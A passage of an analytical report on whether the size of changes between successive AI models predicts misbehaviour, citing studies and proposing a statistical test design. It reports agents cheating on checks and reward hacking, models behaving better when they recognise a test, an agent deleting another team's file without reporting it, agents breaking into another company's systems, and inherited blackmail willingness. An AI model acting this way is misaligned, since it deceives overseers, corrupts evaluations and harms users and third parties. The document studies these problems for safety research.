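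Olmo did change in how often its outputs mentioned that it might be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that these mentions were about twice as common in version 3.1 of the 32-billion-parameter model as in version 3, and that the versions differ only in about three more weeks of reinforcement learning for 3.1. A count of new elements would be zero for both this step and the change in o3. A measure of training compute would register both, but it couldn't show which behavior would change.

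### Why training spreads unrewarded habits

Researchers have begun to explain such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the change in how common a trait is after one training step as the covariance Cov(ω, s), where s is how strongly each possible answer shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when the answers that become more likely also tend to show the trait more strongly.

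Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and 30 percent of its correct answers and 10 percent of its wrong ones involve guessing what the grader wants, or 20 percent overall. If training raises the share of correct answers to 80 percent and changes nothing else, the share of answers that involve such guessing rises to 26 percent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10), even though nobody rewarded it directly.

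Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to propose that more varied training makes reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader, more likely to emerge. This might happen because, if a developer divides training evenly among 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while trying to please the grader can be rewarded on all 100.

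If this is right, a measure of novelty should include the variety of training tasks as well as the amount of compute. A developer that went from 10 kinds of task to 1,000 could make reward-seeking much more likely without changing the amount of compute. The prediction needs more testing on large models, since developers also normally vary training to make a model more useful.

### Does the developer matter more?

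With rockets, the builder's experience mattered as well as the design. AI developers also differ greatly. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

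| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven best models. Even if they had made half of the 20 models, the chance of this happening by luck would be about 1 in 650, assuming the models were independent cases.

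However, Google DeepMind's three models alone span most of the table's range. The two from the newer Gemini 4 generation cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the change of generation may have coincided with an improvement. But Flash models are smaller and cheaper than a developer's best models, which could explain part of the gap.

Inexperience probably doesn't explain the differences between these companies, since all of them had trained many models. Their training methods are a more likely explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* suggests that training techniques, including alignment training, shape the behaviour substantially. This is a problem for any novelty measure based on capability alone. But the tracker has no novelty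 scores, so it can't show whether developers matter more than novelty, and two developers could differ because one makes larger changes from one model to the next.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Comparisons between successive models from one developer hold many of these differences constant. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's Fable on a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34 percent. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate for 5.1 barely changed, to 53 percent, but the rate for 5.2 fell to 7 percent.

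The improvement from 57 to 34 percent may be real, but its size is uncertain. Suppose a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 percent when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate will be about 20 percent, well below its rate in ordinary work. The study took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

Results also depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's ranking, but Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2 on the benchmark that peralice helped develop.

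Developers' own reports, called system cards, should be a better source because a company can run the same tests on every model, but the measurements often change. In Højmark and colleagues' summary, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor found signs of awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, while the card for Claude Fable 5 reports that such awareness grew during training. These findings don't show how much awareness changed from one model to the other. System cards would be more useful for comparison if developers ran a fixed set of tests on both the old model and the new one, with the same tools and time limits.

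Independent researchers face the same difficulty with old models. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models leave out medical information that people need, compares GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The comparison had only one run per question for GPT-4o, while the main study had ten, and the paper describes the samples as too small to show a trend.

### The same model in a team

The best evidence that new conditions matter comes from experiments in which the model didn't change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see their teammates' submissions.

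Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. Of those agents, 94 percent cheated when the system had accepted the teammate's cheat, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. The cheating also carried over to a different problem with no earlier submissions to copy, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

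In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If these are the true rates, by Reznik's formula even a very long record of agents without cheating neighbours should count for only about one use as evidence about agents with such neighbours.

METR's August 2026 report covers OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test. It also describes agents influencing each other in ways their developer had not intended.

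Vaid's experiments come closest to showing that one kind of novelty causes harm, because the researcher controlled what each agent saw. But they cover only one condition, which anyone worried about cheating would think to test.

### Forecasts from earlier models

Developers can predict some properties of a new model quite accurately. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average error at guessing the next word fragment before it finished training the model in 2022, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how many programming problems of moderate difficulty GPT-4 would solve. But a particular ability can change suddenly even when average performance improves smoothly. On a test called hindsight neglect, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

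Misbehaviour is harder to forecast. AISI found that cheating neither rises nor falls clearly with capability, so there is no trend to extend. Small tests also seldom reveal rare behaviour. In 2025 Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic partly solved this second problem by studying how the worst results grow as testers ask more questions, then extending the pattern to far more questions than they had asked. Their forecasts are for the same model in wider use, and a successor may have a different pattern.

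Forecasting from the training data is a more promising approach. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels studied a stage in which Olmo 3 learned from pairs of better and worse answers. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two answers in each pair, and compared this difference with the patterns that represent various values. From this comparison they predicted, without doing any training, which values would change most. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.741.

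This has an advantage over any measure of distance alone because it also predicts the direction of the change. It might have distinguished between Betley and colleagues' two sets of insecure code, though nobody seems to have tried. It also meets the requirement that a novelty measure be complete before the system operates. However, the result comes from one stage of training in a small, 7-billion-parameter model, and it concerns the values a model expresses rather than rare harmful actions.

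### How to run a proper test

A proper test would resemble RAND's study of process plants, with the novelty scores fixed before anyone knew the results. The researchers would need to:

1. List pairs of successive models, including models that a company trained and then decided not to release.
2. Have at least two outside raters score each step before release, using several of the candidate measures, and store the scores where nobody can change them.
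3. Choose one main outcome in advance. It could be that, within six months, the developer withdraws the model or restricts it because of harmful behaviour.
4. Test the old and new models under identical conditions, including the conditions in which customers will use them.
5. Record the schedule and the developer, so that they can compare rushed steps with other rushed steps and each company's large steps with its own small ones.

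Data on outcomes would come partly from users. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, of which software rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified these public complaints, and a popular model will attract more. Researchers would have to divide the number of complaints by the amount of use, a figure companies rarely publish.

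The required number of pairs depends on how strong the effect is. Suppose the bad outcome follows a share p₁ of small steps and p₂ of large ones, with an average of p. The number of pairs needed in each group is approximately:

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

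| Rate after small steps | Rate after large steps | Pairs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 10% | 50% | 20 |

Researchers would therefore need 124 pairs in total to detect a rise from 10 to 30 percent. Gray Swan has published reports on 78 models but cheating rates for only 20, and some of those 20 have no predecessor in the data.

However, a yes-or-no outcome discards information. If researchers instead measured how much the cheating rate changed from one model to the next, they would need about 30 pairs to detect a correlation of 0.5 with novelty. They would need only about 15 if the correlation were 0.67, as it was between new steps and lost output in RAND's plants. A first test is already feasible if someone can score the older models' novelty without knowing how they behaved.

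### Why related models count for less

These numbers rest on the assumption that each pair is an independent case, but models from one laboratory are not independent. They share staff, code, data and safety tests. A model in the middle of a series also appears in two pairs, as the successor in one and the predecessor in the other. Some models are even more closely related. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the same day, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both.

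Faults can pass from one model to another when developers train a new model on an older one's answers. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied such "hereditary traits" in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the older model's answers with a different model's removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. If five successors inherit a fault this way, their failures share one cause and should not be counted as five independent failures.

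Pairs from the same laboratory provide less information than independent pairs if their outcomes are correlated. Suppose each laboratory supplies ten pairs, and the outcomes of any two from the same laboratory have a correlation of 0.3. Ten pairs are then worth 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7 independent ones, and 124 pairs are worth about 34. The loss is smaller if every laboratory takes both large and small steps, because researchers can then compare steps within each laboratory. Adding new laboratories would help much more than collecting more pairs from the same three.

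Researchers could also avoid the shortage by training hundreds of small models themselves and randomly assigning changes to each one. Random assignment would rule out haste and differences between developers as explanations. But the failure to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo is a reason to doubt that the findings would apply to frontier models.
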